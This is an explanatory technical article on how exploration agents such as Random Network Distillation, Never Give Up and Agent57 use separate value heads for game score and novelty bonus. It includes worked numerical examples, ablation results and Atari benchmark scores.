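# Separate value heads for intrinsic and extrinsic reward in exploration agents

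## Training one agent on two rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more numerical reward. Usually a single reward, such as the score in a video game, defines the task. Some agents train on both this *extrinsic reward* and an *intrinsic reward* that they compute for themselves, most often a bonus for reaching situations they have rarely met. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of intrinsic reward to psychology, where Harlow observed in 1950 that monkeys would tackle complex puzzles without any outside incentive.

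The main examples are three systems that play Atari video games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, introduced Random Network Distillation in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Two overlapping teams at DeepMind built the others, described in *Never Give Up* (2020) by Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues and *Agent57* (2020) by Badia, Piot and colleagues. Random Network Distillation and Agent57 keep separate forecasts of future score and future novelty, and a weighted combination of the two guides the agent's behavior. An observer can therefore examine the score forecast by itself, though it is harder to determine how much that forecast reveals about the agent.

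### Returns, values and advantages

A *state* is the situation the agent is in at a given moment, which in a video game is roughly what the screen shows. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as pushing a joystick in one direction. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often by giving each a probability. After every action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that is often zero.

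The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Each reward counts for a little less with every step of delay, because the sum multiplies it each time by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 chooses between two doors. The left door gives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 over three steps, for a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The right door gives 4 at once and nothing afterwards, for a return of 4. With γ = 0.5, the left door's return falls to 2.5, so the right door is better. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps. The horizon is thus about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

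The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a particular policy. The *action value*, written Q, is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state. If the player picks each door half the time, the spot in front of the doors has a value of 6.05, and going left has an advantage of +2.05. If the policy changes so that the player always goes right, the value of the same spot drops to 4.

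Agents seldom know these quantities and have to estimate them. In temporal-difference learning, the standard method, the agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for the current state slightly towards that total. The *critic* is the part of an agent that learns these estimates, which are used to train the rest of the agent, including the *actor*, the part that chooses actions. Some critics have several outputs, called *value heads*, each predicting the return of a different reward.

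### Agents with and without a separate actor

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the training method that Random Network Distillation builds on. PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. The actor plays for a fixed number of steps, and PPO then uses the critic's estimates to compute an advantage for each action. In the simplest form, the advantage is the reward the action brought, plus the discounted estimate for the state it led to, minus the estimate for the state before it. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to shift any action's probability by more than a set proportion, say 20%, in one round. PPO also trains the critic on the same batch of play, and then the actor plays again. The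 critic never chooses actions, so deleting it after training would not change the agent's behavior.

Q-learning has no separate actor. Its network estimates an action value for every available move, and the agent takes the move with the highest one, apart from an occasional random move for the sake of exploration. At the two doors it compares 8.1 with 4 and goes left. During training it moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted *highest* action value in the next state. That maximum builds in an assumption about the future: from the next step on, the agent will take whichever action has the highest estimate, even if the recorded play did something else. The policy whose future an estimate assumes is its *target policy*. In a Q-learning agent the estimates are also the means of choosing, so a change in the numbers can change the next move. (The Never Give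 Up paper does speak of 256 "actors", but these are parallel copies of the agent that play the game and collect data.)

### Sparse rewards and the novelty bonus

Both kinds of agent learn from the rewards they come across, and in some tasks they come across almost none. The usual example is the Atari 2600 game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to get down a ladder, down a rope and down another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) treats the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of those five stages, and reports that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The waiting time grows exponentially with the length of the required sequence. In a toy version, where each state offers one correct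 move and one that sends the agent off a cliff, a sequence of 20 correct moves takes on the order of a million random attempts and a sequence of 30 about a billion.

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that DQN, an early deep Q-learning agent that played many other Atari games at a human level, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of training. Reaching the first key is only part of the difficulty, since Burda and colleagues point out that later agents with no special exploration method reliably average about 2,500 points. Further into the game, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and the agent faces the same exploration problem before each one. Discounting adds to the difficulty because, at γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its original value.

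A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from between the game's own rewards. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) gave their agent a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state. The same screen seldom appears twice in a video game, so they replaced exact counts with a "pseudo-count". They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen and measured how much that probability rose when the screen appeared once more. A larger rise means the screen is less familiar. With their settings, the bonus was 0.5 for a brand-new screen and about 0.005 after a hundred visits. The agent therefore earns a bonus as soon as it reaches a ledge or room it has never seen. As it learns to get there, that bonus shrinks, and the largest remaining bonus lies a little further on. Within 50 million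 frames, the agent was consistently getting through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, at a time when most published agents averaged close to zero points.

Random Network Distillation replaced the visit count in the exploration bonus with the prediction error of a neural network, which falls as screens become familiar. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, its final average was 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. On *Pitfall!*, where rewards are even sparser, PPO found no positive rewards with or without the bonus.

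Novelty is an imperfect stand-in for learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares an agent that inspects its surroundings with one that keeps a randomly changing display running. The display produces a greater variety of observations, so over a long enough horizon a count-based bonus gives more reward for keeping it on, although the agent learns nothing about the world from it. Training a policy on a bonus is also no longer the most efficient way to explore these games. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) describe this as the dominant approach, but their own program explores without a policy. It saves game states, restarts from the most promising ones, and trains a policy only after it has found high-scoring routes. It needs about a tenth as much interaction with the game as standard bonus-driven agents, provided the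 game can be reset to a saved state.

### Which reward, whose future, what goal

An agent with two rewards needs a way to weigh one against the other, and the common choice is a weighted sum. Never Give Up and Agent57 write it as extrinsic reward plus β times intrinsic reward. The number β is the *mixture weight*, and the weighted combination of the two returns is the *mixture*. In the two-door example with γ = 0.9, the extrinsic return is 4 for going right and 8.1 for going left. Suppose the right-hand door opens onto unexplored rooms whose discounted intrinsic rewards add up to 6, while the way left is familiar and earns none. With β = 1, the mixture is 10 for going right and 8.1 for going left, so training will produce an agent that goes right. With β = 0.5, the mixture for going right is only 7, so the agent goes left. The choice switches at a β of about 0.68.

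The player that trained with β = 1 and always goes right has an extrinsic head that predicts game points. The bonus is never part of that head's training signal, however large β is.

The extrinsic head's prediction depends on the policy. This player goes right, so an accurate extrinsic head gives the spot in front of the doors a value of 4, although 8.1 points were available. The bonus isn't part of the reward that the head predicts, but it affects the prediction by changing the policy. A second head predicting the same reward for a target policy that maximizes only score would output 8.1 and be equally accurate.

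Training pushes the policy to raise the mixture, which is 10 for the right-hand door. The extrinsic head does not output this number, and researchers do not usually report it. Badia and colleagues note in the Never Give Up paper that deep reinforcement learning agents typically train on the augmented reward, while researchers measure their performance by the extrinsic reward alone.

A trained policy's goal is the outcome its behaviour steers towards, including in situations that training never covered. Training on a reward does not necessarily produce an agent with the goal that reward expresses, even if, as the reward hypothesis conjectures, every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a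 coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers also found that the actor and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so a critic can be a poor guide to its own actor even when there is only one reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows theoretically that such failures can arise under the usual training objective of maximising expected return.

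The behavior of the player that always goes right is ambiguous in the same way. Its training record fits a player seeking unexplored rooms, quick points, or simply doors on the right. To tell these apart, one would have to swap the doors or let the player get used to the rooms behind the right-hand door.

Each value head tracks one reward, but training pushes the policy towards a mixture of the two, so one head alone may not explain everything the agent does. For example, Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, judging by its extrinsic head, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates.

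How much we can learn from a value head also depends on how the system uses its estimates to choose actions, and the three systems do this differently. Never Give Up estimates the return of a mixture of the two rewards, so it has no separate estimate for either one, except at β = 0, where the mixture is the game score alone.

| Design | Value estimates | Target policy | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|
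| Random Network Distillation (2018) | One critic with two heads, extrinsic and intrinsic | The actor's current policy | A separate actor, which policy-gradient training (PPO) pushes towards the mixture |
| Never Give Up (2020) | One network that takes β as an input and estimates action values for the mixture | The highest action value for the given β | Q-learning: mostly the highest action value for the chosen β |
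| Agent57 (2020) | Two networks, one for extrinsic and one for intrinsic action values | The highest weighted sum of the two, the same for both networks | Q-learning: mostly the highest weighted sum |

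## The two value heads of Random Network Distillation

Random Network Distillation adds a novelty bonus to PPO and gives PPO's critic a second output to forecast that bonus. Two further neural networks produce the bonus, and neither of them ever chooses an action. Burda and colleagues give the *target network* random weights and then freeze it, so it turns each game screen into a fixed list of arbitrary numbers. (It is unrelated to the target policy.) The *predictor* learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent meets. After each action, the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs for the new screen s′:

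i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Here f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. A neural network tends to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training examples, so the bonus fades on familiar screens.

The researchers checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the share of the other digit while keeping the total number of images fixed, and measured the error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. A powerful enough training method might make the predictor copy the target network on every possible input, which would remove the bonus everywhere. In this test, gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, did not generalize that far.

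Random Network Distillation has the agent predict the output of a random network rather than the next screen because some events are matters of chance. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen could get stuck on a randomly changing display, much as a count-based agent can. The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor has a fixed answer to learn. Burda and colleagues also built an agent whose predictor had to guess the random features of the next screen from the current screen and action, and kept everything else the same, including the two value heads. It averaged 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time in these experiments, so the predictor could not tell whether one more step near a doorway would carry the player into the next room, and the agent ended up moving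 back and forth between two rooms.

The bonus from the random network follows events in the game fairly well. In one episode, the agent crossed 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. The bonus spiked when it lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle or picked up an object, with a large spike for the torch.

### From a batch of play to an update

In the standard setup, the current policy plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game, which gives a batch of 16,384 steps. Each step covers four frames of video. For every step, the program stores the screen, the action, the next screen, the game's reward e and the bonus i. Most experiments ran for 30,000 batches, or about 1.97 billion frames.

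Burda and colleagues then divide each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, because the size of the prediction error differs between games and changes during training. The same prediction error can therefore yield a different bonus later in training, and an intrinsic value of 1.0 does not correspond to a fixed amount of novelty. The program also clips the game's own reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a 100-point item and a 1,000-point item both count as 1. The extrinsic head thus learns something closer to a discounted count of scoring events than a number of points.

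The program also rescales screens, because the frozen target network cannot adjust to the scale of its inputs and its output might otherwise barely vary from one screen to another. The program subtracts a running mean from each pixel, divides by a running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The first estimates of the mean and standard deviation come from an agent that moves at random. Only the target network and the predictor receive the rescaled screens.

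Next the program computes two advantages, one for each reward. In the one-step version, with V_E for the output of the extrinsic head and V_I for that of the intrinsic head, they are:

A_E = e + γ_E · V_E(s′) − V_E(s), with γ_E = 0.999

A_I = i + γ_I · V_I(s′) − V_I(s), with γ_I = 0.99

When an action ends the game, the program leaves out V_E(s′), because the agent can't score any more points in that game. It keeps V_I(s′), where s′ is the opening screen of the next game. The full calculation also adds the one-step figures for later steps in the batch, multiplying each by 0.95 times the discount factor once for each step of delay.

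The paper is inconsistent about how the two advantages combine. Its pseudo-code simply adds them, while its list of settings gives the extrinsic reward a coefficient of 2 and the intrinsic reward a coefficient of 1. The likeliest reading is that the pseudo-code leaves out the coefficients, so that the policy trains on:

A = 2 · A_E + 1 · A_I

In the notation of Never Give Up and Agent57, this corresponds to β = 0.5. Reimplementations differ in the weights they use. A tutorial notebook, *Memory for Suprised driven Exploration Classic Control*, multiplies the advantages by 2.0 and 1.0 before adding them. *PPO RND*, a documentation page for a software library, lists the same two multipliers with a default of 1.0 for each. Two agents both called Random Network Distillation may therefore differ by a factor of two in how heavily they weight novelty.

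PPO makes four passes over the batch with a clipping range of 10%, raising the probability of actions whose combined advantage is positive. During the same passes, each value head learns to predict the return from its own reward, and the predictor trains on the new screens. With 128 copies of the game, the predictor uses only a random quarter of the batch. Using the whole batch would make the predictor learn faster, and the bonus could fade before the policy had learned to pursue it.

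The separation between the two heads depends on the network layout, which the paper leaves to its accompanying code. The *PPO RND* library requires the actor and the critic to share the layers that process the screen, with V_E and V_I as two outputs on top. The tutorial notebook, which uses the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, has three separate networks, one for the actor and one for each value estimate. In the shared layout, training V_I also changes the layers that feed V_E, so the features V_E uses depend partly on the bonus even though its training signal does not.

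### One update in numbers

Suppose the player jumps to a ledge that the agent has seldom visited. The jump earns no points, so e = 0, and the rescaled bonus is i = 0.5. The ledge is a slightly worse place for scoring, and the extrinsic head's estimate falls from 3.0 to 2.9. Unfamiliar rooms lie beyond it, and the intrinsic head's estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The one-step calculation gives:

A_E = 0 + 0.999 × 2.9 − 3.0 = −0.103

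A_I = 0.5 + 0.99 × 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.688

A = 2 × (−0.103) + 0.688 = 0.482

The combined advantage is positive, so PPO makes the jump more likely even though it costs expected score. To reverse the sign, the extrinsic estimate for the ledge would have to be below about 2.66. With equal weights the agent would tolerate an even larger loss, down to an estimate of about 2.31. (Some programs, including the tutorial notebook, also subtract the batch's average advantage first. In those, the jump has to beat the average.)

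The same batch trains both heads. For the spot before the jump, the extrinsic head's estimate moves from 3.0 towards 2.897, and the intrinsic head's estimate moves from 1.0 towards 1.688. The lower extrinsic estimate is correct for an agent that jumps to the ledge.

Meanwhile the predictor trains on the ledge's screen, and the bonus there shrinks. Suppose that after many visits it is down to 0.05, and the intrinsic head gives 0.6 both before and after the jump. If the extrinsic estimates are still 3.0 and 2.9, the intrinsic advantage is 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.044. The combined advantage is then −0.162, so PPO makes the jump less likely again, although nothing in the game has changed except how novel the ledge is to the agent.

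### Why the bonus continues past game over

Burda and colleagues wanted two heads mainly so that they could treat the end of a game differently for each reward. A single head could have predicted the sum of the two rewards, as in agents that add a bonus to the score.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" gives the example of Alice, who is playing a video game and suspects that there is a secret room. Reaching it would satisfy her curiosity but takes a tricky maneuver that will probably end the game. If her future reward drops to zero at game over, she may become too cautious to try. For a curious player, the only real drawback of a game over is the boredom of replaying the opening. Her return from novelty should therefore include whatever new things she might find in later games.

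Suppose an untrained agent has never scored, so its extrinsic estimates are all near zero, and it tries a risky jump and dies. The rescaled bonus for the unfamiliar death scene is 0.5, the intrinsic estimate before the jump was 1.0, and the estimate for the opening screen of the next game is 0.9. If the intrinsic return stops at game over, the intrinsic advantage is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the update discourages the jump. If the return continues, the advantage is 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.391, and the update encourages it. Now suppose that later in training the extrinsic estimate before the jump is 3.0. Dying would then have an extrinsic advantage of −3.0, and the combined advantage, with the extrinsic part weighted by 2, would be about −5.6. The agent can therefore take risks early in training and avoid them once it expects extrinsic reward.

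Burda and colleagues also cite an earlier argument that an episodic bonus leaks information about the task. Staying alive usually goes along with playing well, so an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies learns something about playing well even without a reward for the score.

The extrinsic return should not continue past game over, because the agent could then collect a reward near the start, deliberately end the game, and repeat this indefinitely. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 after 100 steps and another every 300 steps after that for as long as the player survives, and the player needs 20 steps to get killed after the first reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, playing on has a return of about 3.5. Dying and restarting every 120 steps has a non-episodic return of about 8.0, so the agent would learn to die. If the return stops at game over, dying after the first reward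 has a return of only 0.9. A non-episodic novelty bonus is much less vulnerable to this exploit, because the opening of the game soon becomes familiar and stops producing a bonus.

A single value head cannot apply both rules. It gives one number for the opening screen of the next game, and at game over the program can include or leave out that whole number, but it cannot include only the part that comes from novelty. Two heads estimate the parts separately, and the program can still add their estimates because the return of a sum of rewards is the sum of their returns.

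Two value heads also allow a separate discount factor for each type of reward. Earlier agents that learned Montezuma's Revenge from expert demonstrations had used high discount factors to anticipate distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value, compared with 5% at 0.99. Burda and colleagues could use the higher discount factor for the extrinsic reward alone.

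"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" gives another reason for separate value heads, which would apply even if both rewards had the same discount factor and were both episodic or both non-episodic. A critic trained to predict each return separately receives more information than one trained only on their sum. This might matter especially for exploration, because the game's reward function stays fixed while the bonus for a given screen changes during training.

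### What the ablations found

Burda and colleagues ran ablations on Montezuma's Revenge, changing or removing one part of the system and comparing the results. Most settings had five runs, each with a different random seed.

The researchers first trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward for the score, to isolate the effect of game over. Agents with a non-episodic bonus found the most rooms and had the highest average score. An intrinsic discount factor of 0.999 led to more rooms than 0.99, and one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. Four of the five runs with 0.999 reached a best score of 6,700 points. The agents picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms. Once such moves became familiar, the agents had no reason to repeat them, so their scores were not consistently high.

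The researchers then added the score back as a reward, with both discount factors at 0.99, and compared an episodic with a non-episodic bonus. Agents with the non-episodic bonus still explored more rooms, but the gap was smaller, and the average score was about the same. The researchers suggest that the extrinsic reward preserves useful behaviors, so the non-episodic bonus adds less. The differences were larger for recurrent policies, which have a memory of earlier screens, but results for those policies were also less stable.

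Burda and colleagues tested the second head directly by using episodic returns for both rewards. One head and two heads then estimate the same total, so any difference would have to come from the additional training signal. They write that two heads "did not show any benefit over a single head", and the single head did slightly better. With five runs and such erratic results on this game, the small difference is weak evidence that a second head does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that splitting the estimate improves learning by itself. They kept two heads for all later experiments because combining different kinds of return required them.

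Changing the discount factors produced the clearest gain in score. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, with the intrinsic one held at 0.99, greatly improved performance. Raising the intrinsic factor to 0.999 as well made performance worse. A single head with a single discount factor could not have represented the best setting. The researchers note that the drop in performance seems at odds with the bonus-only experiment, where a higher intrinsic factor had not hurt. One possible explanation is that the score already gives the agent a reason to plan far ahead, while forecasting novelty over 1,000 steps means predicting bonuses that will have changed by the time the agent gets there.

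The size of this gain is somewhat uncertain. When Burda and colleagues reran the best setting with more seeds, the results differed greatly from the original. They attribute the discrepancy to a few early choices, such as going left or right out of the first room, that can determine how a whole run turns out, and possibly to changes in their code. They advise others to compare against the later runs. The number of runs is also unclear, because a footnote gives five for the discount experiment and ten for the rerun, while the list of seeds in the appendix gives ten and five.

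With the better discount factors, running more copies of the game in parallel raised scores further. A recurrent policy trained on 32 copies averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames. One of its runs visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and had a best score of 17,500. With 1,024 copies the average was 10,070. The researchers held the predictor's batch size constant across these comparisons so that the bonus would fade at about the same rate.

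### Scores in 2018 and later use

The main comparison covered six hard-to-explore Atari games, with three runs per agent. The plain PPO agent also used a discount factor of 0.999. These are the final average scores. "Next-screen bonus" refers to the rival agent that tried to predict features of the next screen.

| Game | Random Network Distillation | PPO without a bonus | Next-screen bonus | Average human |
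|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

In 2018 the result on Montezuma's Revenge was a record for an agent without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best earlier average for such an agent was 3,700. Comparing the result with PPO's does not isolate the effect of the second head, because the PPO agent also lacked the bonus. The next-screen agent had the same two heads and did far worse on that game than PPO, so the quality of the bonus clearly mattered a great deal. Another variant with two heads derived its bonus from the errors of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the screen. It did better than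 PPO but worse than Random Network Distillation.

Burda and colleagues report that their agent seldom reached the last room in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which is locked behind two doors. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To have two keys left for the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The intrinsic reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh that loss. The discount factor of 0.99 probably contributes, since it reduces a bonus 500 steps away to less than 1% of its value.

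Others have since reproduced the main result at least roughly. *Random Network Distillation (RND)*, part of the documentation for CleanRL, an open-source collection of reinforcement learning programs, reports 7,100 points on Montezuma's Revenge from only one run, because each run takes about 250 hours. The bonus also works without PPO or a second value head, and the documentation of another library, DI-engine, suggests combining it with several other learning algorithms.

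The design with separate estimates is still in use, though more as a baseline than as the newest method. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a battle simulator in which teams of agents learn to fight together, and adds Random Network Distillation to a multi-agent version of PPO on two tasks with rare rewards. In both tasks, agents lose reward while they stand within an enemy's range without landing a hit, so they must go through a period of losses before they can win anything. Over five runs per setting, agents with the bonus reached meaningful win rates on one task after about 15 million steps. On the other, they learned faster at first, but the results varied widely, and PPO with a stronger push towards random actions caught up after about 20 million steps.

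Lee and colleagues compute separate advantages for the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards and add them, as in the 2018 pseudo-code. However, they multiply the novelty bonus by its weight of 0.5 before computing any advantage, so their intrinsic value estimates already include the weight. If the weights multiply the advantages instead, as in the tutorial notebook, the intrinsic head predicts the unweighted bonus. Both arrangements can push the policy in the same direction, but with a weight of 0.5, an intrinsic value of 1.0 in Lee and colleagues' system affects the policy twice as much as the same value in the other arrangement.

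## What a value head estimates when the policy pursues a mixture

Random Network Distillation computes one advantage for the score and another for the novelty bonus, then adds them. An agent with a single value head adds the two rewards first and computes one advantage from the total. Under certain conditions both methods give the same advantage, so the policy gets the same training signal.

### When two value estimates add up to one

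Suppose the policy is fixed, both rewards have the same discount factor γ, and the combined reward at each step is w_E·e + w_I·i, where w_E and w_I are the weights. The return is then:

G = (w_E·e₀ + w_I·i₀) + γ(w_E·e₁ + w_I·i₁) + γ²(w_E·e₂ + w_I·i₂) + …

Grouping the terms by reward gives w_E times the extrinsic return plus w_I times the intrinsic return. This is true of every single run of the game. A value is the average return over all the runs the policy could produce, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so:

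V = w_E · V_E + w_I · V_I

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the same result for action values and for any number of rewards. It carries over to advantages, because an advantage is one value minus another:

A = w_E · A_E + w_I · A_I

In the two-door example, adding the weighted values gives the same result as combining the rewards first. A player who picks each door half the time has an extrinsic value of 6.05 in front of the doors. The intrinsic value is 3, because the right-hand door leads to novelty worth 6 and the left-hand door to none. With β = 0.5, the weighted sum is 6.05 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.55. Combining the rewards first gives 8.1 for going left and 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 for going right, which also averages 7.55. Going left has an extrinsic advantage of 2.05 and an intrinsic advantage of −3,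 so its combined advantage is 2.05 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.55. With β = 1, the combined advantage of going left is −0.95, and training would make the player more likely to go right.

These are true values, but an agent has only estimates. Random Network Distillation sums one-step advantage estimates with a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyze in detail in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. In this method, λ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later terms in addition to the discount factor γ. The formula only multiplies rewards and value estimates by constants and adds them, so the estimated advantages for two rewards add up in the same way as the true ones, as long as γ and λ match.

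λ determines how much the critic's errors matter. At λ = 1, the estimates for later states cancel out, leaving the rewards that followed minus the estimate for the current state. An inaccurate critic then makes the advantages noisier but doesn't bias the training signal. At any lower λ, an inaccurate critic biases the signal. With Random Network Distillation's λ of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on later one-step advantage estimates halves about every 11 steps, so the advantage reflects real rewards over the next few dozen steps and relies on the critic for almost everything beyond them.

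Two heads are certain to give the same combined advantage as one head if:

- both heads evaluate the same policy;
- both returns use the same discount factor;
- both returns stop at game over, or neither does;
- both advantage calculations use the same λ;
- the heads are accurate, or at least their weighted sum equals what the single head would have output.

Random Network Distillation deliberately gives its two heads different discount factors and different rules at game over. Burda and colleagues found no benefit from a second head in an ablation that met every condition except guaranteed accuracy.

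### How the split changes learning

When these conditions hold, splitting the critic does not change the objective. It can still change how well the agent learns, because the agent must also learn the value estimates, and two estimates have different errors from one.

Suppose the two rewards have equal weights, and in some state the extrinsic head's estimate is too high by 1 and the intrinsic head's is too low by 1. The errors cancel in the sum, so a single head that output this sum would need no correction. Training still corrects both separate heads, and if they share layers with each other or with the actor, those corrections also change the features those layers produce.

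*Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) shows when a split critic learns exactly as an unsplit one does. The paper splits the value of a single reward into a short-term part and several longer-term parts. The parts add up to the ordinary estimate after every update if they are all linear functions of the same fixed features, have the same learning rate and the same product λγ, and start from matching values. The paper describes this equivalence as "the exception rather than the rule". Deep reinforcement learning agents use neural networks rather than fixed features, and their optimizers usually adjust the step size for each parameter separately, so a critic split by reward may not learn exactly as an unsplit one does either.

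MacGlashan and colleagues tested giving each part of the reward its own value output in soft actor-critic, a widely used method that learns action values and a separate policy. They used eight simulated control tasks whose rewards were already sums of several parts, such as a reward for walking forward and a penalty for falling. The split made the agent considerably worse at first. One cause was that soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation, and the simple split version took the lower estimate separately for each part. If one critic estimates 5 and 2 for two parts and the other estimates 3 and 4, both totals are 7, but the lower estimates add up to only 5. The researchers fixed this by using all the estimates from whichever critic had the lower total. They also changed the training method to protect the output that was improving least.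 With both changes, the split agent slightly outperformed the original on average, though its scores varied more. It did much better on one task, a walking robot with obstacles in its way.

The heads in Random Network Distillation estimate state values and have no such safeguard, so that fault can't occur there. Still, the results suggest that an agent with two heads and an agent with one can learn different policies even when trained toward the same objective.

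### The coin and the unseen room

Additivity depends on both heads evaluating the policy that actually plays, rather than the best policy for their own reward.

In an invented game with a single decision, going left collects a coin for a score of 1, and going right leads into a room the agent has never seen, for a bonus of 2. Either move ends the game, and neither the extrinsic nor the intrinsic return continues afterwards. With equal weights, the mixture is 1 for going left and 2 for going right, so the trained agent goes right.

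A perfect extrinsic head then outputs 0, although the coin is one step away, because the head estimates how many points this agent will collect, and the agent will not take the coin. The best possible extrinsic value is 1, and the agent has come across the coin before, so an output of 0 does not show that no points are available or that the agent has yet to find the coin.

| Estimate | Going left | Going right | Value for this agent | Best possible value |
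|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intrinsic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum, with equal weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The values for this agent correctly add up to 0 + 2 = 2. The best possible values add up to 1 + 2 = 3, which no agent can reach because getting 1 requires going left and getting 2 requires going right.

The extrinsic *action* value of going left does include the coin, and it is 1 whatever the agent usually does. Random Network Distillation's heads estimate only state values, so they don't output this action value. The coin can still affect an advantage if the agent happens to go left. The extrinsic advantage of that move is 1 − 0 = +1 and the intrinsic advantage is 0 − 2 = −2, so the total is −1, which makes the move less likely next time. Once the agent always goes right, the coin no longer appears in any advantage.

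PPO's policies sample actions from learned probabilities, so the values are usually less extreme. An agent that goes left 5% of the time has an extrinsic value of 0.05 and an intrinsic value of 1.9. As the room becomes familiar and its bonus drops below 1, training shifts the agent towards the coin, and the extrinsic value rises to 1 even though the coin was always there.

### Changing the weights after training

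The heads' outputs don't include the weights, so an observer can combine the estimates using any weights. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the result is the value of the existing policy under the new weights, not what the agent would achieve after retraining with them. For the player who always goes through the right-hand door, setting the novelty weight to zero gives a value of 4, whereas a player retrained without the bonus would get 8.1.

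The size of a value is also a poor guide to how much a reward affects the agent's choices. Suppose the invented game also gives the player 10 points for making any move at all. The extrinsic head now outputs 10 and the intrinsic head 2, but the agent still goes right for the bonus, because it gets the 10 points either way. Removing the bonus would reverse the choice, but removing all the points would change nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues use a test of this kind, called *influence*, which measures how much the direction in which training pushes an action would change if one reward were left out. In one run of their robot with obstacles, the reward for moving forward had the most influence most of the time. The penalty for falling had the most when the robot was close to falling into a pit, or stuck but still standing.

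They add that value estimates are less closely tied to decisions in methods that train the policy on observed returns. PPO partly does this, since its advantages combine observed rewards with the critic's estimates.

A single value also merges rewards that arrive at different times. With a discount factor of 0.999, an extrinsic value of 0.9 could come from a reward of 0.9 on the next step or a reward of 1 about 100 steps later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes how to separate these cases by splitting an action value both by reward and by the step on which each reward is expected. The result still describes only one policy, so it would show no coin at any step for the agent that goes right.

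Trained value heads also make errors. MacGlashan and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and compared its predictions with the returns it later received. Most matched well, but the prediction for the landing reward went flat near the end. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving that reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so it couldn't tell how close the reward was. Adding an input for how long the spacecraft had been motionless largely fixed the problem. The predicted value of crashing also sometimes rose above zero, although a crash could only reduce reward. An extrinsic estimate near zero can therefore mean that the agent will pass up available points, that there are none to score, or that the estimate is wrong. Comparing the estimate with the points the agent later scores can reveal an error, but it can't show whether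 points were available.

### What changes with two discount factors

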